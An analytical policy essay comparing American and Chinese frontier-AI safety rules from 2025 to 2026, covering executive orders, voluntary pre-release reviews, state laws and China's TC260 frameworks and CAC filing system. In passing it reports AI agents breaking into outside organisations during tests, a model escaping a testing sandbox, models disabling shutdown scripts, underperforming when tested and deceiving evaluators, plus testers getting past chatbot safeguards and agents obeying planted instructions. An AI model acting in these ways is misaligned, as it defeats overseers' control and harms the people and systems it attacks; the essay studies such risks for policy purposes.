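The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration. More than 60 governments signed, including China's, according to Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025). The declaration called for AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" (Hallam, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, 2025). China's decision to sign surprised some observers.

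The United States broke no promise by refusing to sign the Paris declaration, because signing a declaration in 2023 had not committed it to sign later ones. Nor did the refusal directly make anyone less safe, since the declaration was so general that a signatory could comply without changing any rule. Britain also refused, but its stated reason was nearly the opposite of Vance's complaint about overregulation. According to Hallam, a British government spokesman said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. China's signature also committed it to little, so the contrast in Paris is weak evidence of which government had stronger safeguards at home. The refusal, particularly in combination with Vance's speech, is better evidence of how the administration wanted others to see it.

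### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

CAISI kept more of its old mission than Lutnick's tone suggested. It would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for dangerous capabilities. It would concentrate on "demonstrable" risks to national security, with the Commerce Department citing cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Two new tasks had a clear competitive purpose. CAISI would examine foreign AI systems for hidden vulnerabilities and foreign influence, and help resist burdensome regulation of American technology by other governments.

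The department's examples left out the evasion of human control, which Biden had named in his order. The word "demonstrable" may matter here, because testers can show that a current model helps with a cyber attack by having it attempt one, but they would find it much harder to show in advance that a future model will escape its operators. A centre limited to demonstrable risks could postpone work on that risk until an incident occurs. Still, the word does not rule out such tests, and a cautious official could read it broadly.

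CAISI did carry out tests. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that it had fixed two security flaws the centre had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Later that month, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, twelve times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

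So the government kept its promise to test willing companies' models, but withdrew the wider safety mission. Publishing a rival's weaknesses protects users but also helps American companies sell their products. The work with OpenAI is stronger evidence of concern for safety, because it made an American product safer and offered no other obvious advantage over China. However, it took OpenAI very little time.

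### What the AI Action Plan kept

Trump had asked for an AI action plan within 180 days. His advisers published it essentially on time, on 23 July 2025. Trump signed three more orders the same day, on data centres, exports of American AI and ideological bias in models the government buys.

Several passages of the plan would have fitted comfortably in Biden's order. Its drafters acknowledged that even developers poorly understand how frontier models work inside. They recommended:

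- a research programme on interpretability (explaining why a model produces a given output), on control and on robustness;
- a wider system of testing, with methods that agencies and companies could share;
- government evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, led by CAISI;
- screening of orders for synthetic DNA, so that a customer could not easily buy the ingredients of a dangerous pathogen.

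The main reason given for the interpretability research is that unpredictable systems would be hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. On that reasoning, safety research helps the government deploy AI more widely. The research may be just as useful against runaway models, whatever the motive.

Under the plan, NIST was also to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies. Agencies that distribute funds were to consider whether a state's AI regulations might hinder the use of those funds. The plan contained no replacement for Biden's reporting rule.

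CSIS's *Experts React* (2025) collects responses to the plan from specialists at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Navin Girishankar, who heads its economic security department, counted more than 90 actions and called the plan partly a bet that deregulation would "deliver innovation with safety". He gave it high marks for ambition but doubted that the government could coordinate so many agencies. James Lewis, a senior adviser, praised the plan because it did not "obsess over potential (and often imaginary) AI risks". His reading fits the plan's emphasis better than its contents, which include a request for research on control. A government that thought the risks imaginary would have little reason to request such research, though it could easily include such passages to satisfy critics.

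Matt Pearl, another of the CSIS experts, noticed that the plan and the three orders mentioned China only twice, and relatively offhandedly, even though he thought competition with China was their main motive. The stated reasons for American AI policy may therefore be incomplete.

Nearly all the safety passages were recommendations to agencies, and few had dates. The plan came with no new money, because Congress controls spending. In July 2025 the government had yet to meet these new aims.

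### The attempt to stop the states

By 2025, Congress had not passed the AI laws that state legislatures were writing. House Republicans responded to the states by adding a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to a budget bill, which the House passed on 22 May 2025. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws aimed specifically at AI, including those on catastrophic risks, discrimination and deepfakes. According to Abiri, supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China.

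There is a good case for a single national rule. A developer sells the same model in every state, and fifty sets of requirements could conflict or cost more than they are worth. But the House offered no federal safety standard in exchange, so the most likely result would have been ten years without specific rules on frontier models at either the state or federal level.

Senators tried to save the measure by tying it to federal broadband money, and a proposal to shorten it to five years also failed. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. The House and the administration had wanted to go considerably further than the Senate would, so it is misleading to treat "the United States" as having one intention. However, many senators were defending state authority, children's safety or musicians' rights rather than voting on frontier risk.

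The moratorium would have reduced the protection Americans had, so it bears on whether that protection was adequate. It did not break or withdraw a federal safety promise, because the federal government had never promised to leave regulation to the states.

Congressional leaders failed again in early December, when they could not attach preemption to the annual defence bill. On 11 December 2025, Trump acted without Congress, ordering the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband funds. He also asked for a proposal for a "minimally burdensome" national law, and said it should not override state laws on child safety and some other subjects.

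Every state law on AI remained in force after the order, but the threat could discourage a legislature that needed the money or feared a lawsuit. Trump also promised in the order to seek a national framework that would protect children and communities. At the end of 2025 that framework did not exist, while the measures against state laws already had deadlines. As in January, the government was moving to remove rules before it had written their replacements.

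### Was the administration consistent because it was open?

Defenders of the administration can reply that there was no gap between its words and its practice. Trump said he would repeal Biden's order, repealed it, and explained that he wanted American dominance. Vance told governments in Paris that their approach was wrong. In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed his speech as a "full-throated rejection" of precautionary regulation.

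The administration's words and actions in January and February 2025 matched closely, and its party's platform had openly announced the repeal of Biden's policy. This supports the view that the administration was sincere about deregulation. It is a weaker defence of the United States as a country, because other governments had dealt with Washington on the basis of that policy.

The reply also depends on describing the administration's position as deregulation only, when officials kept saying that they wanted safety too. Vance said so in Paris, Lutnick's department included work on dangerous capabilities in CAISI's mission, and the Action Plan called for research on control. Because the administration kept those goals, it can be judged by them, and by December 2025 its record was mixed. CAISI was testing models, and agencies still had to test their own high-impact systems. But no developer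 had a federal duty to report a dangerous test result, and no federal body had gained the power to act on one.

The clearest case of a missed commitment is in biosecurity. In 2024, Biden's science office issued a framework under Order 14110 that required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened their orders. On 5 May 2025, Trump ordered the office to revise or replace it within 90 days, with stronger enforcement. The administration missed its own deadline in early August, less than two weeks after its Action Plan had called for the same kind of screening. The most likely explanation is understaffing rather than bad faith, and nobody has shown that competition with China played a part.

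## United States: safety testing returns on a voluntary basis in 2026

At the start of 2026, no federal rule required developers to tell the government that a model was dangerous. Two developments made that harder to defend. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit hidden flaws in real software on its own, and at first offered it only to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems. The model alarmed officials, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), even though the administration had earlier cut the staff and funding of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and it led to a presidential order in June. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their models had also breached other organisations during tests, as Nolan reported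 in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). These incidents came too late to influence the June order, but they added to the pressure for further measures in the autumn.

### The May draft

By early May, the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting all new models before release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials preferred a weaker system that would give the government first access to a model but no power to block it. The draft order circulating on 20 May followed the weaker design. Developers would voluntarily share their models with the government at least 90 days before public release, and would also give access to some operators of critical infrastructure.

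Trump called off the signing on 21 May, hours before the ceremony. He said he didn't want "to do anything that's going to get in the way" of the American lead over China and everyone else, according to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026).

Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* named three people who had persuaded the White House to stop: Musk, who owns xAI; Zuckerberg, who runs Meta; and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until March. Some economic officials and members of the vice president's staff sided with them. According to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026), Sacks believes that any federal regulation will harm American innovation and sees the country in a potentially existential race with China. PYMNTS reported that Musk publicly disputed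 that he had pressed for the delay.

OpenAI supported the order, according to Semafor's source. Some of Trump's followers did too, including his former strategist Steve Bannon. Improve the News' *Trump Halts AI Executive Order Over China Concerns* (2026) counted Bannon among the disappointed safety advocates. The industry and the president's coalition were therefore both divided over the order.

Both sides had reasonable concerns about the length of the review. Ninety days is a long wait when AI capabilities advance within months, and because the review was voluntary, a company that skipped it could release its model three months before a rival that took part. But the US government had needed roughly two months to organise a response to Mythos, as Raul Brens noted in a collection of expert reactions from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues,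 in *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*). A short review might end before hospitals and utilities had repaired anything.

Trump stopped a safety measure and gave competition as his reason, which is good evidence that he put competition ahead of safety that day. But twelve days later he signed a version that kept much of the draft's structure and cut the review period to 30 days.

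### What Trump signed on 2 June

In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump first boasts about cutting the "bureaucratic constraints" of the Biden years. He then acknowledges that advanced AI creates "new national security considerations" and gives agencies two sets of instructions.

The first set concerns defence against hackers. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening federal systems and to help places such as rural hospitals and community banks get security tools. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse where companies and officials could share information about software flaws found by AI and coordinate fixes.

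The second set concerns frontier models. Within 60 days, the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, were to develop classified tests for "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that passes a threshold in those tests is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

The same agencies were to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a company can ask whether a model it is building is covered, and can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The company can also work with officials to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

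Two changes in the order's wording matter as much as the cut from 90 days to 30 that most accounts describe. The May draft called for *at least* 90 days, while the signed order allows *up to* 30, so a company that gives officials a model for two days still complies. The period is also now counted back from release to trusted partners instead of public release. If those partners had a model for four weeks before the public did, officials could have it for 58 days in all, but the order sets no minimum for either period.

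The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so they are narrower than Biden's reporting rule. But officials could learn more from the new review in one respect, because they can examine the model itself instead of relying on a company's account of its own tests.

It also moved work away from CAISI, and Tess deBlanc-Knowles of the Atlantic Council warned that companies might not know which agency to approach. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raised the more serious objection that the NSA's director controls both the standard and the decision on whether a model meets it, with no outside check. The federation proposed that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, assess the evaluations.

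### Whether the plan could work

Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), another think tank, explained how the order is supposed to reduce risk (Ferren and Nguyen, in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*). Defenders receive a powerful model first and use it to find flaws in common software, and the clearinghouse distributes the fixes. The aim is to fix the flaws before attackers have a model of similar ability.

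Ferren doubted the second step most. Finding flaws is often easier than repairing them, and school districts or water plants may take a long time to install a fix, if they ever do. The federal government has also cut its cybersecurity workforce. He thought the head start might be short, because researchers had already reproduced Mythos-style searches for flaws with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Some criminals may not need AI at all, since stolen passwords can be cheaper.

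His CFR colleague Vinh Nguyen was more hopeful, but pointed to a problem with the threshold: a model that looks unremarkable when tested alone may become a powerful hacking tool once someone connects it to other software. If the NSA sets the threshold too high, dangerous systems will escape review, and if it sets it too low, the few people able to do this work will be overwhelmed.

Trump did not specify what officials would do if a review identified a serious risk. Nitansha Bansal, also of the Atlantic Council, said the order's value would depend partly on their response.

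### What happens if a company declines

The order provides no penalty for a company that declines. Trump cited no specific statute as his authority, whereas Biden had relied on one to compel reports. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The NSA can test a model once it is on the market, and can classify it as covered without the developer's agreement. In this narrow sense, Breaking Defense (2026) is right to argue that developers still cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight. But the classification creates no duty, and no provision requires a company to hand over an unreleased model.

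Companies still have reasons to take part. Ferren expected the leading American laboratories to cooperate, if only to prevent stricter regulation later. A person familiar with the talks said the laboratories wanted to stay in the government's "good graces", according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and said it was more arbitrary than anything under Biden. The administration's conduct that month gives his complaint some support.

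### The June suspension and later reviews

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials feared that users could bypass the models' safety features. According to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. On 26 June more than 100 approved American organisations and agencies regained access to Mythos 5. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, though some limits on Mythos remained for organisations outside the United States.

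The administration used export controls for this, so it did not need the June order. Section 3(c) of the order limits only what officials can claim to do under that section, and the order left every other federal power in place. In a comparison of the order with China's rules, written for the Atlantic Council, Matt Petit said that the order prohibits agencies from mandating code audits or permits before release, but the text does not go that far.

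The government kept a leading American model from most of its customers for 18 days, which hurt an American company and may have reduced the American lead. Accepting that harm is close to the kind of act that would show real concern about safety. But there are two reasons to be cautious about reading it that way. The directive was about foreigners' access, not whether the models were safe for Americans to use. And the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a "supply-chain risk" in February after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

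A grudge is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however, because OpenAI received similar treatment later in June, even though it had supported the draft order. At the administration's request, it first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. According to McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

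Two more cases are public. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release (Forlini, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). OpenAI then submitted GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated as having a critical level of cyber capability. Altman said the review was not mandatory, then added, "But we of course did it" (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Astra*).

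Voluntary review has therefore had some practical effect. The largest developers have taken part, and officials have delayed or narrowed at least two releases. But officials acted case by case, under criteria that outsiders could not see. Slaughter and May reported concern that such decisions depend on a few individuals. For example, Amazon reportedly raised its concerns about Mythos with Treasury Secretary Bessent, although he did not directly oversee AI testing.

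### A framework the public cannot read

A White House official said that the voluntary framework was complete by its 1 August deadline. The administration then declined to publish it. The official told Axios that just because something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

Most of what is known about the framework comes from people who attended or heard about meetings with companies on 4 August. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Several officials share the reviews. During a review, the model stays in a high-security environment, employees have limited access, and detailed logs record who uses it.

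That last condition could matter for loss of control. Developers often use a new model internally long before they sell it, and one of the models behind the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. However, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, when a developer may already have been running the model for months.

The framework also leaves out open models. This spares smaller developers a burden, although some of them told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models with apparent government approval. The omission is strange from a safety standpoint, because a check before release is most useful for open models. A company can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall an open one after people have downloaded it.

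Chris McGuire of CFR called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Keeping the cyber tests secret makes sense, because publishing them would help developers train for the test and might show attackers what to try. But Trump's order classifies only the tests and the threshold. Those risks don't explain why the public cannot read the terms of access or learn how the government chooses trusted partners.

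### The September Accord

In mid-September, Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president. Two weeks later, on 29 September, he and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document in which the companies agreed to adopt four layers of control:

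- controls during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats, and preventing models from hacking or gaining access they should not have;
- an internal team to check that the controls work and fix any problems;
- an independent outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the board to oversee both.

The Accord is broader than the June order. It covers biological and chemical threats, and its first layer deals with models that break into systems without being told to. The Commerce Department left that risk out of the examples it gave for CAISI's work in 2025, and the summer's incidents are probably why it has returned.

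It has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) found no formal enforcement mechanism. The signatories said only that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Its form is close to that of the voluntary promises Biden obtained in July 2023. Its provisions for auditors and boards are more detailed, but three years of progress have also made the models much more dangerous.

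Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign them, which could matter if someone harmed by a model sues. Cooperating without a statute also carries legal risks for the companies. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

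### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with three other officials, including Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). They are to consult companies, consumers, religious groups and others, then report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by early February 2027. Trump said the Force's purpose is to ensure that the country "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence".

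*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have long answered to an industry body, but a statute and a federal regulator back it. Without similar backing, an AI body could do little about a company that left.

The Force met for the first time in late October to discuss how existing laws could apply to AI. This may prove to be its most useful work, because those laws already bind companies. Ferguson's FTC is investigating several leading developers over possible unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expected the agency to compel testimony and documents. Such investigations can lead to penalties after something has gone wrong, but they are a poor substitute for requiring companies to test models first.

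In his June order, Trump also told the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The main hacking statute generally requires prosecutors to show that the defendant acted knowingly or intentionally, so it fits a criminal who uses a chatbot much better than a developer whose agents attacked a company on their own.

### State laws and the attempts to override them

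The clearest duties on American frontier developers come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same general threshold as Biden's rule, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. They must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

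New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes similar duties, requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has gone further by requiring safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring. In October, California added laws that create a process for validating AI auditors.

| Measure | Dangers covered | What developers do | If they refuse |
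|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting rule, revoked January 2025 | Weapons, cyber attacks, evasion of human control | Report training runs, security and test results | Breach of a federal duty |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | Cyber attacks | May give officials access for up to 30 days | No penalty |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; unintended access by models | Controls, internal checks, outside audits, board oversight | No penalty |
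| California's act, in force since January 2026 | Catastrophic harm, including from loss of control | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |

The administration has kept trying to limit state AI laws. In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge them in court, as Trump had ordered the month before. In March the White House published recommendations for a national law that would preempt state rules it considered unduly burdensome. The department has since moved the task force's work into a larger Super Intelligence Task Force, announced on 5 November. It coordinates the lawsuits the department brings over AI and advises on legislation that avoids "burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). State legislators have continued to propose AI laws,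 introducing more than 1,800 bills in 46 states by July.

State law should count as part of the American record when the measure is how adequately people are protected. A developer based in California cannot easily run one safety programme for Californians and another for everyone else, so the state's rules probably protect people across the country. Leaving them out would make American protection look weaker than it is.

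The state laws should not count as evidence of the federal government's sincerity, because it did not write them and has spent much of its effort trying to override them. They also do not repair its own record on promises, just as a diligent Chinese city would not excuse a ministry in Beijing. The federal government deserves credit only for the constitutional system that lets states act against its wishes, and no particular administration chose that system.

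### What kind of gap remained

In 2025 Trump narrowed the gap between American rhetoric and practice by promising less. The gap widened again in 2026, when his administration returned to the language of safety before it created any binding federal duty to match. The gap mostly reflects an aim the administration has not met. Officials called the June framework and the Accord voluntary from the start, so if a company declines a review, the government has not broken a promise.

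Defenders of the administration see the voluntary design as a deliberate balance between safety and American competitiveness. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, described the June order as a "common-sense approach" that would also secure American dominance, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Kit Conklin of the Atlantic Council supported examining the riskiest models without requiring licenses or "ceding the innovation race to Beijing".

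That position is coherent, and Americans probably had more protection in December 2026 than a year earlier, since officials now see at least some dangerous models before the public does. But the protection depends on the goodwill of companies and a few officials, who could relax it without changing a published rule, and outsiders might not find out. Trump's statements don't help to predict what they will do. In September he dismissed every guardrail except himself, and in November he said he did not mind guardrails.

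The strongest push for binding rules is now in Congress. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would give oversight to a civilian agency and require risk management and outside evaluation. Democrats are due to take over the Senate's committees after the November midterm elections. Maggie Hassan, the incoming chair of the homeland security committee, has promised an early hearing on AI risks and called for legislation, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

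Hassan was responding to a report she had requested from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. In less than 12 hours of testing, GAO staff got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and obtained usable help from each with planning an attack. They ran too few trials to compare the four products. But the GAO published embarrassing results about leading American models, which the executive branch had not done with its own reviews. Any bill that follows will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

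## China: stated AI risks and the rules that bind companies

Chinese companies, unlike American ones, need a regulator's acceptance before they offer a chatbot to the public. That alone doesn't show that China guards better against the dangers of frontier AI, because a binding rule may not address those dangers. The test for both governments is whether somebody can enforce a duty that addresses each risk the government names.

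### The risks Beijing names

Xi set out the leadership's position on 25 April 2025, at a study session of the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Party. He said that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks. He called for new laws and ethical rules, and for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. His published remarks were general, and most of the detail comes from the standards committee TC260, which has issued a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024.

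TC260 released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024. *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (Mark, 2024), an explainer for companies, describes it as non-binding guidance. Version 1.0 already included a loss-of-control scenario. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, TC260 could not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The committee also warned that AI could help people without expertise design nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

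TC260 published Version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. It added principles for grading risks by severity, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. TC260 also warned that AI might suddenly leap in intelligence and then seek power, and adopted "preventing loss of control" as a principle. According to a later expert commentary on the website of the CAC, the internet regulator, this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern in the new version about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

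TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much more concrete. In the preface, the committee says that AI has begun to accelerate its own development through self-improvement and might advance beyond human foresight and control. The listed model risks include taking permissions and resources without authorisation, deceiving evaluators, hiding real abilities and refusing users' commands. A boxed passage describes reported cases in which models altered or disabled the script meant to shut them down, deliberately did worse once they noticed they were being tested, or escaped an isolated environment and broke into real outside systems to raise their test scores.

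TC260 names no developer, but the last case closely matches the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Since the best-known incidents were American, Beijing had little to lose by listing them. But Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got around a British government testing sandbox in August, according to The Straits Times.

The committee's list is also much broader than an American reader would expect. TC260 counts foreign export controls as a safety risk inherent in AI, because they can cut off the supply of chips and software. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary in OhmyNews, found several other items in version 3.0 with no American equivalent, including threats to ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and the loss of cultural diversity. The term *anquan* easily covers all of these.

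Some officials put the political dangers first. On 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released version 3.0, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote in an article that hostile use of AI could threaten China's "political security, institutional security and ideological security", according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). He was most worried about foreign adversaries using AI. He also warned that AI was getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws, and named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as a danger to Chinese infrastructure.

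Two months later, *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, went further than Chen on loss of control, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post also noted that some readers may take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that *Qiushi* did not call for a slowdown.

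It is unclear how version 3.0 ranks development and safety. In a single sentence, TC260 gives the two equal weight, makes innovation the "first priority", and calls the prevention of risk the starting point and goal of its work. A developer could quote that sentence to support almost any decision, though TC260 is at least open about wanting innovation.

### How the binding system works

The central rule is the set of Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. For a company with a new chatbot, the process runs roughly as follows:

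1. The company works out whether the measures apply. They cover anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China.
2. It prepares its training data. It must use lawful sources, respect copyright, obtain consent for personal information where the law requires it, and give clear rules to the workers who label the data.
3. It assesses the model's security before launch. This duty falls on services that could influence public opinion or mobilise society, a phrase broad enough to take in almost any popular chatbot.
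4. It files the model. The company sends its assessment, test questions, list of blocked keywords and labelling rules to the CAC's provincial office, which can run its own tests before it passes the file to Beijing. The company also files details of its algorithm, under a rule that the CAC first wrote for recommendation systems.
5. After launch, it handles complaints and watches for banned output. When it finds some, it must stop it, adjust or retrain the model, and report the matter to the authorities.
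6. Regulators can inspect the company. It must then explain where its training data came from, how much there is, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works.

A company that breaks these rules faces penalties under the statutes on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where no statute applies, regulators can issue a warning, order a correction and suspend the service. Since January 2026, the amended Cybersecurity Law has allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious violations.

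The security assessment shows which dangers worry the regulator in practice. Under a technical standard that TC260 issued in 2024, a company had to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% had to be acceptable. It also had to put at least 1,000 test questions to the model and get acceptable answers to 90% of them. A separate bank had to contain at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, with 95% refused in testing.

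These thresholds make sense for content control, because an occasional politically unwelcome answer is an embarrassment that the company can correct the next day. They suit catastrophic risks poorly. A model could pass with unacceptable answers to 100 questions out of 1,000, and even one good answer about how to make a pathogen could be dangerous. A bank of questions also cannot show whether a model would deceive its evaluators, since a model able to do so would give the expected answers.

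By the end of October 2026, the CAC had registered 1,245 generative AI services under its filing system, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). Another 955 applications that run on a registered model had completed a simpler procedure with local authorities. The CAC added 133 services in September and October, or about two a day. At that pace, officials probably check most filings against a standard list instead of investigating what each model can do. The figures count services rather than models or companies, so they are a poor guide to how many frontier models the CAC has examined.

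Since 1 September 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated or Composed Content* (2025) have also required companies to label AI-generated content in two ways. An explicit label is a text, sound or graphic that users can plainly notice. An implicit label is stored in the file's data, where a platform's software can find it even if users cannot. A mandatory national standard sets out how companies must apply both.

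The newest binding rules took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover human-like companion services, meaning chatbots that imitate a personality and build an emotional relationship with the user. In its draft of December 2025, the CAC proposed that providers remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use and have a human take over if a user threatened suicide. A service would need a security assessment once it reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The draft also barred companies from making emotional dependence a design goal.

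The companion rules are hard to explain purely as censorship. They contain the usual bans on political content, but the CAC also acted against a product that Chinese companies wanted to sell, and dependent users are profitable. The rules are decent evidence that the government cares about some harms to its citizens for their own sake. They do not cover models that escape control.

The CAC enforces its rules. It said in June 2025 that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed some 960,000 pieces of content. The campaign's targets included unfiled services, face-swapping tools and unlabelled content. Enforcement intensified in 2026 because of the labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). No comparable campaign against unsafe training or testing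 of frontier models is publicly known.

### Which named risks the rules cover

The table sets the main risks that Chinese bodies have named against the duties that companies face.

| Named risk | Binding duty on companies | What Beijing leaves to guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banned political content | Security assessment, filing, removal of output, inspection | Little |
| Fake content that passes as real | Explicit and implicit labels | Little |
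| Unlawful or poor training data | Duties on sources, consent and labelling of data; inspection | Most defences against deliberate data poisoning |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Companion-service rules since July 2026 | Similar risks from robots |
| Help with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons | General ban on illegal content | Specific tests of what a model can do |
| Cyber attacks with AI | General cybersecurity and criminal law | Tests of a model's hacking ability before release |
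| Agents that exceed their permissions | No dedicated rule yet; a mandatory standard is in preparation | Agent guidelines, practice guides and Framework 3.0 |
| Deceiving evaluators or refusing shutdown | None specific to the risk | Framework 3.0 |
| Escape from test environments | Criminal law on hacking, after the event | Framework 3.0 |
| Self-improvement beyond human control | None | Framework 3.0 |
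| Abuse of open-weight models | Duties on anyone who offers the model to the public as a service | Duties on the original developer |

China's binding rules place many duties on companies for risks from what a chatbot tells its users, at the top of the table, and almost none for risks from what a model does. Their coverage of the middle rows is arguable. For example, a chatbot that explained how to make a nerve agent would break the general ban on illegal content, so Chinese companies have a reason to train their models to refuse. But the rules don't require companies to measure how much real help a determined user could get.

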